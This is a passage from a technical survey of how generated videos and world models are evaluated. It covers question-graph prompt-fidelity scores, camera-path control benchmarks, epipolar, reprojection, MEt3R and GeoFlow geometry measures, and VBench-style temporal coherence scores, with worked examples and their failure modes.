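*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, June 2026) adapted the linked questions to video. Its graph has three kinds of question. Object questions check that the things in the prompt are present, and action questions check that they do what the prompt describes. Physics questions check consequences that the prompt doesn't state, such as whether a pillow dents when a ball lands on it.

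Links run from objects to actions, from actions to physics, or between questions of the same kind. If the answer to a parent question is no, the program marks all the questions below it as no without asking them. For example, if a ball never falls, the question of whether it falls correctly is also marked no. The answering model receives the whole video and one question at a time. It writes a free-form answer and then classifies it as yes or no, because Pothiraj and colleagues found that asking for a bare yes or no discouraged reasoning. The score is the share of yes answers, either over the whole graph or for each kind of question.

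One could write the following graph for the ball-and-box prompt. Clip A swaps the two colours, and in clip D the ball stops and restarts by itself before finishing its route.

| Question | Depends on | Clip A | Clip D |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1. Is there a ball? | | yes | yes |
| O2. Is the ball red? | O1 | no | yes |
| O3. Is there a box? | | yes | yes |
| O4. Is the box blue? | O3 | no | yes |
| A1. Does the ball roll? | O1 | yes | yes |
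| A2. Does the ball go behind the box? | A1, O3 | yes | yes |
| A3. Does the ball come out on the other side? | A2 | yes | yes |
| P1. Does the ball roll without stopping and restarting by itself? | A1 | yes | no |
| P2. Does the box hide the ball while it is behind? | A2 | yes | yes |
| P3. Does the ball stay round as it rolls? | A1 | yes | yes |
| Score | | 8/10 = 0.80 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

The scores for each kind of question are more useful than the totals. Clip A loses marks only for objects, where it gets 0.50, and clip D loses marks only for physics, where it gets 0.67. The object and action scores measure prompt fidelity, while the physics score mostly measures physical plausibility, so adding them together brings back the problem of the single overall score.

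The score also depends on how the questions are worded. Suppose the language model had written "does the red ball roll?" for A1 and made it depend on O2. Clip A has no red ball, so A1 would become a no, and so would every action and physics question below it. Only O1 and O3 would still be yes, and the same clip would score 0.20. This could easily happen, since one of the action questions in Pothiraj and colleagues' example names "the brown tennis ball". Averaging over many prompts hides most of the effect. When Pothiraj and colleagues generated the questions three times, each model's overall average varied by only about 0.02 to 0.06.

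### How well the graph agrees with people

To test the method, Pothiraj and colleagues built a dataset called FinePhyEval from 65 prompts in Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed physics experiments. They generated a video for each prompt with each of Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1, and people rated the 195 videos from 1 to 5 for objects, actions, physics and overall match. The table compares several measures with the overall ratings. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's ρ uses their ranks. It is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line.

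| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Physics Question Scene Graph, GPT-5.5 answering | 0.478 | 0.456 |
| Physics Question Scene Graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro answering | 0.467 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly for a rating | 0.382 | 0.360 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph, given the whole video | 0.302 | 0.265 |
| VideoScore, a model trained to rate videos | 0.289 | 0.378 |

The two Gemini rows are the fairest test of the graph because the same model answers in both. The graph raises the correlation from 0.382 to 0.467. The best result is 0.478, with a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.58 for 195 videos, so its lead over the direct rating is probable but not certain. The correlation is also modest. Its square is 0.23, so a straight line through the graph's scores would account for less than a quarter of the variation in human ratings.

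People's ratings of overall match correlated most strongly with their physics ratings, at 0.85, compared with 0.66 for their action ratings and 0.44 for their object ratings. This isn't surprising for prompts about physics experiments, but it makes the headline figure a poor test of prompt fidelity. The separate scores are a better test. The graph's object score correlated at 0.59 with the human object ratings, and its action score at 0.68 with the human action ratings.

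### Where questions fall short

Errors by the answering model are the largest known problem. The language models wrote good questions. On 20 prompts, at least 92% of them matched questions people had written, and together they covered at least 95% of the human list. Answering them was much harder. People answered 444 questions about 30 videos, and GPT-5.5, the better of the two models tested, agreed with them on 88.4% of the object questions, 63.4% of the action questions and 64.6% of the physics questions. Guessing would get about half of the questions right.

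The models also tended to answer yes. In one video, smoke shoots sideways from burning paper like a flare, but the answering model described it as rising with a slight drift, as smoke normally does. Tilak and colleagues were worried about this bias toward the plausible.

When people answered the questions instead, the correlation with overall ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.80. This suggests that the graph is sound and that better answering models would improve the measure. The 0.80 is a rough figure, though, if it comes from the 30 videos that people answered questions about. The gains within each kind of question were much smaller, from 0.68 to 0.73 for actions and from 0.48 to 0.57 for physics, with none for objects. It's not clear why the overall figure rose so much more.

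More accurate answers can't catch errors that no question covers. If the language model hadn't generated P1, clip D would have scored 9/9. Physics Question Scene Graph also checks only interactions that follow from the prompt, so a lamp floating in the background doesn't lower the score. Questions drawn from the prompt similarly miss extra objects and actions, which Pothiraj and colleagues told their raters to mark down.

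*FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by also deriving requirements from the video itself. A model lists the states of objects in sampled frames, such as whether a door is open or closed, and then proposes rules that the events should obey. These unstated rules are used for separate scores for physics, consistency and sound, while the prompt-fidelity score still uses only requirements stated in the prompt.

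FVScore also checks the order of events. Each requirement has an operator that turns frame-by-frame confidence into one number. "Always" takes the average over the relevant frames, "Eventually" takes the highest value, and "Until" checks that one thing holds or happens before another. If a guard must tap a badge before a door opens, a door that opens slightly too early should lose points. An earlier method, NeuS-V, multiplied confidences across frames for "Always", which lowers the scores of long videos. If a detector is 95% confident in every frame, the product is 0.36 for 20 frames and 0.13 for 40, although the longer video is no worse.

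On 400 videos made from complicated prompts, with conditions such as deadlines and exceptions, FVScore's prompt-fidelity score had a Pearson correlation of 0.579 with human ratings. The next-best method, which also uses questions, reached 0.408, and VBench, a widely used suite of automatic measures, reached 0.112. Part of FVScore's lead comes from examples of errors people tend to mind. Without them, it reached 0.550. Its lead is much smaller on simpler prompts. On one set with a single event per prompt, FVScore reached 0.734 and a plain vision-language judge 0.691. Splitting the prompt seems to matter most when its parts depend on each other.

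### When the input is an action or a camera path

For a world model driven by key presses or a camera path, prompt fidelity means how closely the generated video follows those inputs. One can measure this by recovering the camera's path from the video and comparing it with the commanded path.

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldExam*, do this in a benchmark of 1,474 cases and 20 models. They use VGGT-Ω, a network that estimates depth and camera position from video frames. Let p_t be the recovered camera position at frame t and p*_t the commanded one, both measured from the first frame. The position error over T frames is

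e_t = min over s ≥ 0 of (1/T) × Σ |s × p_t − p*_t|

The rotation error e_r is the average angle, in degrees, between the recovered and commanded camera directions. The scale s is there because a single moving camera can't distinguish a small step in a small room from a large step in a large one. The score combines the two errors:

camera control = 100 × √[(1 − e_t/0.5) × (1 − e_r/15)]

Neither bracket can go below zero. A position error of 0.1 and a rotation error of 3° give 100 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 80. A camera that follows the right path but points 15° off on average gets 0.

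Only some of the models accept an exact path. For models driven by keys, Yang and colleagues cut the video where the key changes and check each piece for motion in the right direction. For models driven by text, they use a prompt such as "The camera moves forward, then pans right". A program splits the video where the motion changes and matches the pieces to the commands in order. The prompt gives no durations, so they judge these models on direction and order.

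The next table shows five of the models. The visual average combines five general measures of quality and stability, and the last column repeats the camera test with a different reconstruction network, Depth Anything 3.

| Model | Input | Camera control | Visual average | Camera control, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVerse | camera path | 97.33 | 77.49 | 96.93 |
| FantasyWorld | camera path | 18.46 | 80.23 | 18.24 |
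| WorldPlay | keys | 92.74 | 80.58 | 88.31 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | text | 63.29 | 81.28 | 54.61 |
| Veo 3.1 | text | 40.83 | 80.03 | 21.27 |

NeoVerse, WorldPlay and Hailuo 2.3 are the best of their kinds. Here, visual quality is a poor guide to how well a model follows the path, since FantasyWorld has a higher visual average than NeoVerse but mostly ignores the path. Yang and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend on the reconstruction network, because the overall scores on this part of the benchmark changed by only 3% on average and the leaders stayed the same. But those scores include many measures that hardly use the recovered path, and Veo 3.1's camera control score fell by almost half, so the middle and bottom of the ranking are much less certain than the top. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) partly addresses this by running the same path estimator on real reference videos, so that the estimator's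 errors affect both sides of the comparison.

The free scale s creates another problem. If the commanded positions are 1, 2 and 3 steps forward and the recovered ones are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, s = 2 makes the error zero. That is reasonable for a single movement, but for models driven by keys, Yang and colleagues fit a new scale to each piece of the video. The second press of "forward" could therefore move the camera a tenth as far as the first without increasing the error.

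*StrideWorld* (2026) avoids this by measuring the camera motion per command in a model's first steps and comparing later steps with it. Most of the fifteen open models tested kept a steady pace while a single action was held. On routes that combined several actions, some models often stalled, and most of the completed routes ended away from the position expected from the model's own initial camera motion.

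A path error also doesn't show how quickly the camera responds to a command. *WorldMark* (2026) separately measures whether the camera moves in the commanded direction, how cleanly it does so, how quickly it responds to a new command and how stable the motion is. The models that responded fastest were often the least stable. The model with the best visual quality came last on both direction and response time when the camera had to move from place to place. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) checks each keystroke over a short window as well as the shape of the whole path.

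Moving a character is harder than moving the camera. Yang and colleagues track the character through the video, place it in the reconstructed scene and compare its direction of travel with the command. LingBot-World, which takes key presses as input, scored highest at 55.47. Veo 3.1, the best of the models driven by text, scored 37.28. Often the camera moved instead of the character, or nothing moved.

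Geometric measures can't determine whether a character swung a sword or opened a door. *WildWorld* (2026) handles such actions by showing Gemini 3 Flash the generated clip and the real one and asking whether both show the same action. Yang and colleagues have GPT-5.5 answer checklists about consequences that the input doesn't state, such as a crate moving when a character walks into it. Veo 3.1 scored 75.96 on these object tests and LingBot-World scored 25.94, although LingBot-World did better on controlling the character. On 800 videos, the checklist scores had a Spearman's ρ of 0.86 with human scores, far better agreement than Pothiraj and colleagues found. However, the human raters saw the same ten still frames as GPT-5.5, so neither could catch an error that happened between those frames.

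## Spatial coherence and the geometry of one scene

Recovering a camera path from a video makes sense only if the frames show a single scene. Spatial coherence has three parts that need different tests: planar layout, occlusion and three-dimensional consistency.

Planar layout is the arrangement of objects in the picture, such as a ball to the left of a box. One frame is enough to check it, but the result holds only for that camera position. A ball that appears left of the box from the front appears right of it from behind, so the two may correctly swap sides as the camera moves during a video.

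A single frame shows which object occludes which, so it can reveal an impossible order, such as a ball that touches the floor well behind a box but covers part of the box. It can't show whether the hidden part of an object still exists.

Three-dimensional consistency means that one solid scene could have produced all the frames. A single frame can reveal bad perspective, but little else. Every frame of clip B, for example, shows a well-formed box. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on generating 360-degree stereo video, similarly notes that two views can each look correct but show inconsistent versions of the scene.

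### Matching points and their lines

Suppose a camera photographs one corner of the box from two positions. The corner and the two camera positions define a plane, which cuts the second picture along a line called the epipolar line. If the box hasn't moved or changed shape, the corner must appear on that line.

The fundamental matrix F is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the line for any point. It depends on the lenses and on how the camera moved, but not on what is in the scene. If x = (column, row, 1) is a point in the first frame and x' is the matching point in the second, then in a rigid scene

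x'ᵀFx = 0

Real matches never give exactly zero, and the size of the result depends on how F is scaled. The Sampson distance corrects for this:

S = (x'ᵀFx)² / [(Fx)₁² + (Fx)₂² + (Fᵀx')₁² + (Fᵀx')₂²]

The subscripts denote the first and second entries of each vector. The denominator measures how fast x'ᵀFx changes when either point moves, so S approximates a squared distance in pixels.

The simplest case is a camera that slides sideways without turning. Every epipolar line is then horizontal, and F has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). A corner at column 300 and height 50 gives Fx = (0, −1, 50), so it must stay at height 50. Suppose the generated video puts it at column 275 and height 56:

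- x'ᵀFx = −56 + 50 = −6, and its square is 36.
- The first two entries of Fx are 0 and −1, and those of Fᵀx' are 0 and 1, so the denominator is 2.
- S = 36 / 2 = 18.

Here the number is the sum of the squared distances that the two points move in the smallest repair. Each point moves 3 pixels, so that both sit at height 53, which gives 3² + 3² = 18. The square root of 18 is about 4.2 pixels, whereas well-calibrated systems usually stay below 1 or 2 pixels, according to *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025).

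The fundamental matrix F between two frames of a generated video is not known in advance, so a program has to estimate it from the video. Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025), in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, sample every Nth frame and match distinctive points between successive samples. They then estimate F with RANSAC, which fits F to many small random sets of matches and keeps the F that the most matches agree with. The video's score is the average Sampson distance.

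They also tested whether a lower Sampson distance means a better video. They generated three videos for each prompt and trained the text-to-video model Wan2.1 to prefer the ones with the lower distance. The average distance fell from 0.190 to 0.131, and the share of videos that people labelled geometrically consistent rose from 54.1% to 71.8%. This is good evidence that the distance corresponds to something people can see, at least for the still scenes with a moving camera used in training.

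### The wrong depth on the right line

The test can miss errors in depth. In the sliding-camera example, any point at height 50 passes, whatever its column, even though the column shows how far away the point is.

If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels slides 10 centimetres sideways, a point at a depth of Z metres shifts horizontally by 500 × 0.1 / Z = 50 / Z pixels. A corner 2 metres away should therefore move 25 pixels. If the model moves it only 10 pixels, the corner appears to be 5 metres away, but its Sampson distance is still zero. The two frames alone are consistent, because a rigid scene could have a corner at 5 metres.

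A third frame can reveal the inconsistency. Suppose the camera slides another 10 centimetres and the corner appears at columns 300, 275 and 265 in the three frames. The shift between the first two frames implies that the corner is 2 metres away, and the shift between the last two implies 5 metres. A fixed point can't be at both distances, yet every pair of frames passes the epipolar test.

Reprojection error detects the contradiction. A program finds the one three-dimensional point that best explains all the frames, projects it back into each frame, and measures how far it lands from where the video shows it:

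reprojection error = average over frames of |observed position − projected position|

The best point in this example lands at columns 297.5, 280 and 262.5, so it misses by 2.5, 5 and 2.5 pixels, an average error of 3.3 pixels. The cameras lie on one straight line, which is the worst case for the epipolar test. If the camera also rose or moved forward, the epipolar lines would have different directions, and sliding along one would usually mean moving off another.

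*MBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in video world models, reports both errors for pairs of non-adjacent frames and converts each error E into a score exp(−E). If it averaged over three frames as above, the corner would score a perfect 1 for epipolar error and 0.04 for reprojection error.

Another approach, used in *Do View-Consistent Representations Matter for Camera-Controlled Video Generation?* (2025), is to fit two three-dimensional models of the whole scene to separate sets of frames from the same video and measure the distance between the models. If the frames show one scene, the two models should agree. A good fit to individual frames isn't enough, though. *GeoT2V-Bench* (2026) found videos whose reconstruction matched each frame closely but implied the wrong motion between frames.

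### MEt3R and its imagined scenes

Matching distinctive points leaves most of each picture unchecked. Newer measures use neural networks that estimate a depth or position for every pixel.

Asim, Wewer and colleagues (2025), in *MEt3R*, score two images I₁ and I₂ in four steps:

1. A network called DUSt3R predicts a three-dimensional position for every pixel of both images, without being told where the cameras were.
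2. DINO, an image network trained without captions, describes each part of each image by an embedding, and another network sharpens these to one embedding per pixel.
3. The program uses the predicted positions to project both sets of embeddings into the first camera's view.
4. It averages the cosine similarity over the pixels where the two projections overlap. This gives S(I₁, I₂).

The program then swaps the images and combines the results:

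MEt3R = 1 − ½ × [S(I₁, I₂) + S(I₂, I₁)]

The result lies between 0 and 2, and lower is better. For example, similarities of 0.98 and 0.96 give 0.03. Asim and colleagues tested the measure on 100 filmed camera paths through houses and on generated versions of the same paths. In the next table, PSNR compares frames pixel by pixel after shifting one frame onto the next, and higher is better.

| Source of the frames | MEt3R | PSNR |
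|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.022 | 33.5 |
| DFM, which builds a 3D scene internally | 0.026 | 39.6 |
| MV-LDM, which generates several views at once | 0.036 | 28.5 |
| PhotoNVS, which generates each view from the last | 0.069 | 25.1 |
| GenWarp, which generates each view separately | 0.120 | 21.4 |

MEt3R ranks real video first and the models in the order one would expect from their designs. PSNR ranks DFM above real video because DFM's pictures are blurry, which hides small differences. Of three image-to-video generators, Stable Video Diffusion had the best MEt3R score, 0.032, but it also made the shortest and smoothest camera moves.

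This validation used images that all came from one scene or something close to it. In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) tested MEt3R on sets of images that plainly do not show one scene. They added a photograph of a different place, mixed photographs from several places, covered parts of the images with noise, or used pure noise. MEt3R scored the damaged sets worse than the intact ones in only 23% of comparisons, and it rated pure noise as more consistent than real photographs every time.

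The main cause is that the reconstruction networks always return a scene. In the most mixed sets, about 89% of image pairs showed unrelated places, but DUSt3R found no overlap in only 26%. The cosine similarity then compares pixels that the network wrongly matched. Replacing the plain average with a statistic more sensitive to outliers raised the success rate to 71%, but did not help with pure noise.

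Paul and colleagues got better results from COLMAP, an older reconstruction program that discards matches that fail the epipolar test and can leave a camera unplaced. Their best score multiplies the share of pixels with a usable depth, the agreement between two depth estimates, and the range of viewing angles covered by the cameras COLMAP placed. Eleven people made 959 comparisons between videos from eight methods for generating new views of a scene. With nine input photographs per scene, the COLMAP score ranked the methods almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.98, against 0.24 for MEt3R.

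The 0.98 probably overstates how well the score measures fine geometry. It is based on eight methods, and the range of viewing angles alone reached 0.93. A method whose output COLMAP can't reconstruct at all gets a low score, and people dislike it too, but this agreement is little evidence that the score detects small errors in an otherwise sound video.

### WorldScore's reprojection error

*WorldScore* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures three-dimensional consistency with DROID-SLAM, which estimates a depth for every pixel and a position for every camera, then adjusts both until they fit the motion in the video as well as possible. The reprojection error is the mismatch that remains, averaged over points visible in both of two consecutive frames. Duan and colleagues convert this error to a score from 0 to 100. They chose DROID-SLAM over COLMAP because DROID-SLAM uses all the points,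 whereas COLMAP keeps only good matches.

Among the 19 models tested, LucidDreamer, which builds a three-dimensional scene, scored highest with 90.37. CogVideoX, given a starting image, was the best of the video models with 86.21. Runway's Gen-3 scored 68.31 and T2V-Turbo 38.72. *OneWorld* (2026), which presents a three-dimensional scene generator, uses the same protocol and reports 84.98 for indoor scenes and 78.21 for outdoor ones.

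Because the program adjusts its depth and camera estimates to fit the video, it can probably compensate for part of an error. If a wall bulges slowly, a slightly wrong depth may explain most of the change. *GeCo* (Gu, Hur and colleagues, 2025) describes reprojection measures of this kind as good at checking rough alignment but often too coarse to detect small local warps.

One measure compares optical flow with rigid flow. Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. Rigid flow is how far the pixel should move, given its depth, if only the camera moved. A difference between the two reveals warping. Optical flow has nothing to match in areas that come out from behind something, so a separate comparison of depths covers them.

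To test this, Gu and colleagues took real clips, replaced one frame in each with a slightly warped copy, and checked which frame scored worst on each measure. With about 20 frames per clip, random guessing would pick the warped frame about 5% of the time.

| Measure | Clips of single objects | Clips of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| MEt3R | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| GeCo, depth part | 42.1% | 84.6% |
| GeCo, motion part | 71.6% | 89.2% |
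| GeCo, both parts | 55.7% | 92.3% |

MEt3R is barely better than guessing on objects. In another test, a new object appeared in a place that something had briefly hidden. The motion part marked the new object with an average precision of only 4%, compared with 62% for the depth part and 83% for the two together. Warps and false reappearances are both failures of spatial coherence, but a measure can detect one very well and the other very poorly.

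### GeoFlow and scenes with moving things

Most of these measures assume that nothing in the scene moves. *GeoFlow* (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to relax that assumption with a score that has a geometric part and an appearance part.

The geometric part also compares optical flow with rigid flow. For each pixel, GeoFlow computes

flow error = |observed flow − rigid flow| / (|observed flow| + |rigid flow| + 1)

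The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. The depth error is the relative difference between the depth carried over from one frame and the depth predicted in the next. The pixel's quality is (1 − flow error) × (1 − depth error), with each error capped at 1. If a pixel moves 10 pixels to the right where the camera's motion predicts 8, its flow error is 2 / (10 + 8 + 1) ≈ 0.11. With a depth error of 0.10, its quality is (1 − 2/19) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.81.

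The appearance part follows each patch along the observed flow and compares its DINO embeddings at the start and end. A walking dog fails the geometric test but should still look like the same dog. The final score is a weighted average of the two parts.

Ackermann and colleagues used the score to train Wan2.1 and compared it with other training signals. The MEt3R values seem to be multiplied by 100.

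| Training signal | MEt3R after training | Sampson distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.21 | 5.45 |
| Rating by Gemini, a vision-language judge | 7.26 | 4.41 |
| Epipolar error | 5.73 | 3.09 |
| MEt3R | 5.72 | 3.26 |
| GeoFlow | 4.59 | 2.71 |

Training on GeoFlow lowered MEt3R more than training on MEt3R itself did, so the gain isn't just the result of optimizing the metric used to evaluate it. But the epipolar run used a different training set-up because it was unstable in the standard one. The comparison also has no human ratings, only Gemini's, which rose from 8.43 to 8.58.

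### Hard cases

The easiest way to score well on a geometric measure is to generate a still video, because repeating one frame keeps every point in place and makes the error zero. Kupyn and colleagues found that training on Sampson distance alone cut a standard measure of how much their model's videos moved from 0.751 to 0.627. They had to add a penalty for stillness, which brought it back up to 0.710. Among the models that Gu and colleagues compared on indoor scenes, LTX-Video had a lower inconsistency (0.038) than Veo 3.1 (0.196), but the average pixel in its clips travelled 21% of the image diagonal over the whole clip, against 136% for Veo 3.1. *VideoGPA* (2026) removes static videos before scoring, and *EPIC* counts a score as valid only if the video has real parallax, meaning that near things shift more than far ones. A camera that only turns on the spot produces no parallax, since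 turning shifts near and far pixels alike.

Moving objects cause the opposite problem by giving a correct video a bad score. A single F can describe the camera's motion but not also a car's. Ackermann and colleagues reduced the effect by comparing frames only four apart, so that objects have little time to move. In *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation*, Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the camera's position separately from different regions of the picture and measure how much the estimates differ. GeoFlow allows for separate moving objects but not for scenes where everything changes shape, such as rough water or a large fire.

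Whether movement is an error sometimes depends on the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that models keep generating a spinning globe even when the prompt describes a still scene. Their measure counts the spin as a geometric error, but a spinning globe is spatially coherent, so the error is one of prompt fidelity.

Blank walls have no distinctive points to match, and repeated patterns such as tiles have too many that look alike. Kupyn and colleagues report that some bad videos get good scores, and the reverse. They also tried LightGlue, a learned matching program, and found that it picked matches from the clean parts of damaged videos, which made the error misleadingly low. Paul and colleagues report that COLMAP often fails on blank, shiny or repetitive scenes. These failures are visible, but a coherent video of a white corridor might still get a bad score.

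Points reflected in a flat mirror obey the epipolar constraint, because the reflection behaves like a second rigid room behind the glass. Curved chrome doesn't work this way, because highlights slide across it as the camera moves. Asim and colleagues compare embeddings instead of pixels partly because reflections and brightness changes in real video lower pixel-based scores. But a measure that ignores correct changes in a reflection will probably ignore wrong ones too.

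Consistency tests cannot detect a scene that is consistent but wrong. If the prompt specifies a cube and the model generates a slab that stays the same slab from every side, all the errors are zero. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), which evaluates world models for robots, therefore measures separately whether a video forms one coherent scene and whether that scene matches the true geometry. *GAE* (2026) runs the same estimator on generated videos and the corresponding real ones to compare their camera paths. Both comparisons require a real scene, which a prompt like "a red ball rolls behind a blue box" doesn't provide.

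### Why similarity can't replace geometry

A much simpler method is to embed each frame with CLIP or DINO and check that the embeddings stay similar. The VBench suite does this with CLIP to measure background consistency. In their review of such measures, Gu and colleagues list this one as unable to diagnose small deformations or false reappearances.

CLIP and DINO learned to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same kind of thing, so a box made half as tall again should get a similar embedding. Duan and colleagues give the example of a mountain whose grass shifts and smears from frame to frame. The CLIP and DINO embeddings hardly change because every frame still shows a mountain. Even MEt3R, which lines up the pixels before comparing DINO embeddings, mostly missed the warped frames. Asim and colleagues also tried embeddings from MaskCLIP, a relative of CLIP, and from DINOv2, but both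 separated consistent from inconsistent models less clearly than DINO did.

CLIP score, which measures how well frames match the text, is no better as a substitute for measuring geometry. *Illusion or Integrity?* (2026) sorted videos from three generators into ten groups by CLIP score and counted how many in each group met a geometric standard. The proportion stayed flat or fluctuated as CLIP score rose.

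In WorldScore, Duan and colleagues use CLIP score to measure what they call content alignment. Across their 12 video models, content alignment is negatively correlated with three-dimensional consistency, with a Spearman's ρ of about −0.73. T2V-Turbo scores 69.14 for content alignment and 38.72 for consistency, whereas CogVideoX with a starting image scores 36.73 and 86.21. This is probably because, as Duan and colleagues observed, models given a starting image tend to stay near its viewpoint, which makes consistency easy and new content rare. The correlation therefore doesn't show that matching a prompt damages geometry, but choosing a model by CLIP score could still pick one of the least consistent.

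### The four clips

The verdicts in the next table follow from how the measures work. They aren't results of a test on such clips.

| Measure | A: colours swapped | B: box changes shape | C: ball changes behind the box | D: ball stops and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampson distance | no | yes, if frames are far enough apart | no | no |
| Reprojection error over many frames | no | yes | no | no |
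| WorldScore, 3D consistency | no | probably | no | no |
| MEt3R | no | probably not | no | no |
| GeoFlow | no | probably | no | no |

Geometric tests suit clip B best, but their results still depend on the spacing of frames. Suppose the box is 200 pixels tall and grows by half over 50 frames. Its top edge then rises by 2 pixels per frame, which gives a Sampson distance of 2² / 2 = 2 between neighbouring frames. The square root is 1.4 pixels, within the normal range for a good camera. Between frames ten apart, the edge is 20 pixels off and the distance is 200. If the box grew wider instead of taller, its corners would move roughly along their epipolar lines, and only a test with three or more frames would be reliable.

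The error in clip C goes undetected because no two neighbouring frames show the change. The red ball goes behind the box, and several frames later a larger green one emerges. GeCo's depth test might flag the green ball as something that wasn't there before, but it would also flag the red ball if it correctly reappeared, since the test assumes that nothing moves.

In clip D, the geometric part of GeoFlow can give a higher score when the ball stops for no reason. Suppose the camera is still and the ball moves 10 pixels per frame. Its flow error is 10 / 11 = 0.91, so its pixels have a quality of at most 0.09. When the ball stops, their quality can reach 1. If the ball covers 5% of the frame, the frame's average can rise by about 0.045.

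## Temporal coherence, from smooth frames to ordered events

A video has to change, so a measure of temporal coherence must separate the right changes from the wrong ones. Take the prompt "a candle burns down on a table while the camera looks round the room". A good clip needs four properties, and it can have each one while lacking the next:

- Smoothness means that neighbouring frames differ only by small, continuous changes. A clip in which the candle slowly swells into a wine bottle is smooth, but the candle doesn't keep its identity.
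- Persistence of identity means that each object stays the same object. A candle that stays the same candle but grows taller as it burns has this property, but the order of events is wrong.
- Correct order and pace mean that states follow one another in the right sequence and at a believable speed. The candle may burn down properly whenever it is on screen. But if the camera turns to the window for ten minutes and the candle is no shorter afterwards, the clip lacks memory.
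- Memory means that things outside the view continue to exist and to change.

The most common automatic measures mainly cover smoothness, and some of them cover identity.

### Similarity between frames

Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, split the quality of generated video into 16 scores, each with about 100 prompts of its own. One of them, subject consistency, uses DINO to embed each frame. If d_t is the embedding of frame t, scaled to length 1, a clip of T frames gets

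subject consistency = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (t = 2 to T) ½ × [d_1 · d_t + d_(t−1) · d_t]

In the subject consistency formula, the first term is the cosine similarity between each frame's DINO embedding and the first frame's, and the second is its cosine similarity with the previous frame's. Background consistency uses the same formula with CLIP image embeddings. Huang and colleagues chose DINO for subjects because it isn't trained to ignore differences between members of the same class, such as two cows.

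The two terms detect different errors. If the candle turns into a bottle over 81 frames and the embedding rotates by 1 degree per frame, the cosine between neighbouring frames is 0.9998, but the average cosine with the first frame is only 0.70. The clip scores 0.85, and nearly all of the loss comes from the first-frame term. That term also penalises correct changes. If the prompt asks for a leaf to turn from green to red, a clip that shows the change scores lower on this term than one where the leaf stays green.

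Some world models are tested for temporal consistency only by comparing neighbouring frames. *Matrix-Game* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that generates Minecraft scenes from key presses and mouse movements, and measures its temporal consistency by the average CLIP similarity between adjacent frames. Matrix-Game scored 0.97, against 0.95 for MineWorld and 0.94 for Oasis, two earlier models. People who compared the three judged Matrix-Game the most temporally consistent about 90% of the time. The CLIP scores also put Matrix-Game first, but its lead of 0.02 doesn't show how clear the difference was to viewers.

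### Clips played backwards and frozen clips

The neighbour term on its own is

N = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (t = 2 to T) cos(d_(t−1), d_t)

N is the same whether a clip is played forwards or backwards. Reversing the clip keeps every pair of neighbouring frames and only swaps the order within each pair. Since cos(a, b) = cos(b, a), each pair adds the same value to the sum.

**A frozen clip has the highest possible N.** N is an average of cosines, so it can't exceed 1, and a frozen clip reaches 1 because all its frames are identical.

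The video of the candle growing taller therefore gets the same N as the video of it burning down, and a photograph of the candle scores better than both.

The first-frame term is also 1 for a frozen clip, so such a clip gets the maximum score under the full VBench formula. Reversing a clip can change the first-frame term, but the change depends on which frame comes first, not on the proper order of events. Suppose a clip has three frames with embeddings A, A and B, and the cosine between A and B is 0.8. It scores 0.90 forwards and 0.85 backwards. A clip that runs B, A, A scores 0.85 forwards and 0.90 backwards.

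### Errors in pixels

Embeddings can miss fine flicker, so other measures compare pixels. Warping error uses the optical flow between two frames. If f(p) is the flow at pixel p of frame t, then

warping error = average over visible pixels of |frame t+1 at p + f(p) − frame t at p|

If a point on a ball has a brightness of 0.60 and the optical flow moves it 10 columns to the right, the pixel there in the next frame should also have a brightness of about 0.60. If its brightness is 0.50, the error is 0.10. The measure leaves out points that something covers in the next frame. It detects flicker well, because the colours change without any movement to explain them. A slow change of shape is harder to detect, because the flow can follow the changing outline. A frozen clip has no flow and an error of zero.

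VBench's score for motion smoothness relies on frame interpolation. A program removes every second frame, and a network trained to fill in missing frames guesses each one from its neighbours. If e is the average difference between the guessed and the removed frames, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the score is

motion smoothness = (255 − e) / 255

Over a fraction of a second, real motion is close to a straight line or a simple curve, so a guess at the middle frame based on its neighbors should be good. If a ball is at columns 0, 10 and 20 in three successive frames, guessing the midpoint of the outer two gives the correct middle position. If the ball is at 0, 18 and 20, the same guess is 8 columns off.

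The formula puts most videos very near the top of the scale. An average error of 5 brightness levels gives 0.98. All three Minecraft models scored 0.98 on a measure of this kind, so it couldn't distinguish them. Playing a clip backwards should also make little difference to the score. If the frames are numbered from 0 to an even number, the program removes the same frames in both directions, and the network fills the same gaps from the same neighbours in swapped order.

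Interpolation error can detect uneven motion, but *HorizonFlow* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, points out that VBench doesn't measure how motion is spread over short groups of frames. Many generators work on compressed units that each become four frames of video. A ball might move 4 pixels in every frame, or 16 pixels in one frame and none in the next three. The average speed is the same, but the second clip stutters. *HorizonFlow* therefore measures how strongly the motion repeats every four frames and divides by the average motion, so that fast clips aren't penalised. This only tests whether the pace is even, so a candle that burns down smoothly in five seconds would pass, even though that is unrealistically fast.

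### Does a motion score close the loophole?

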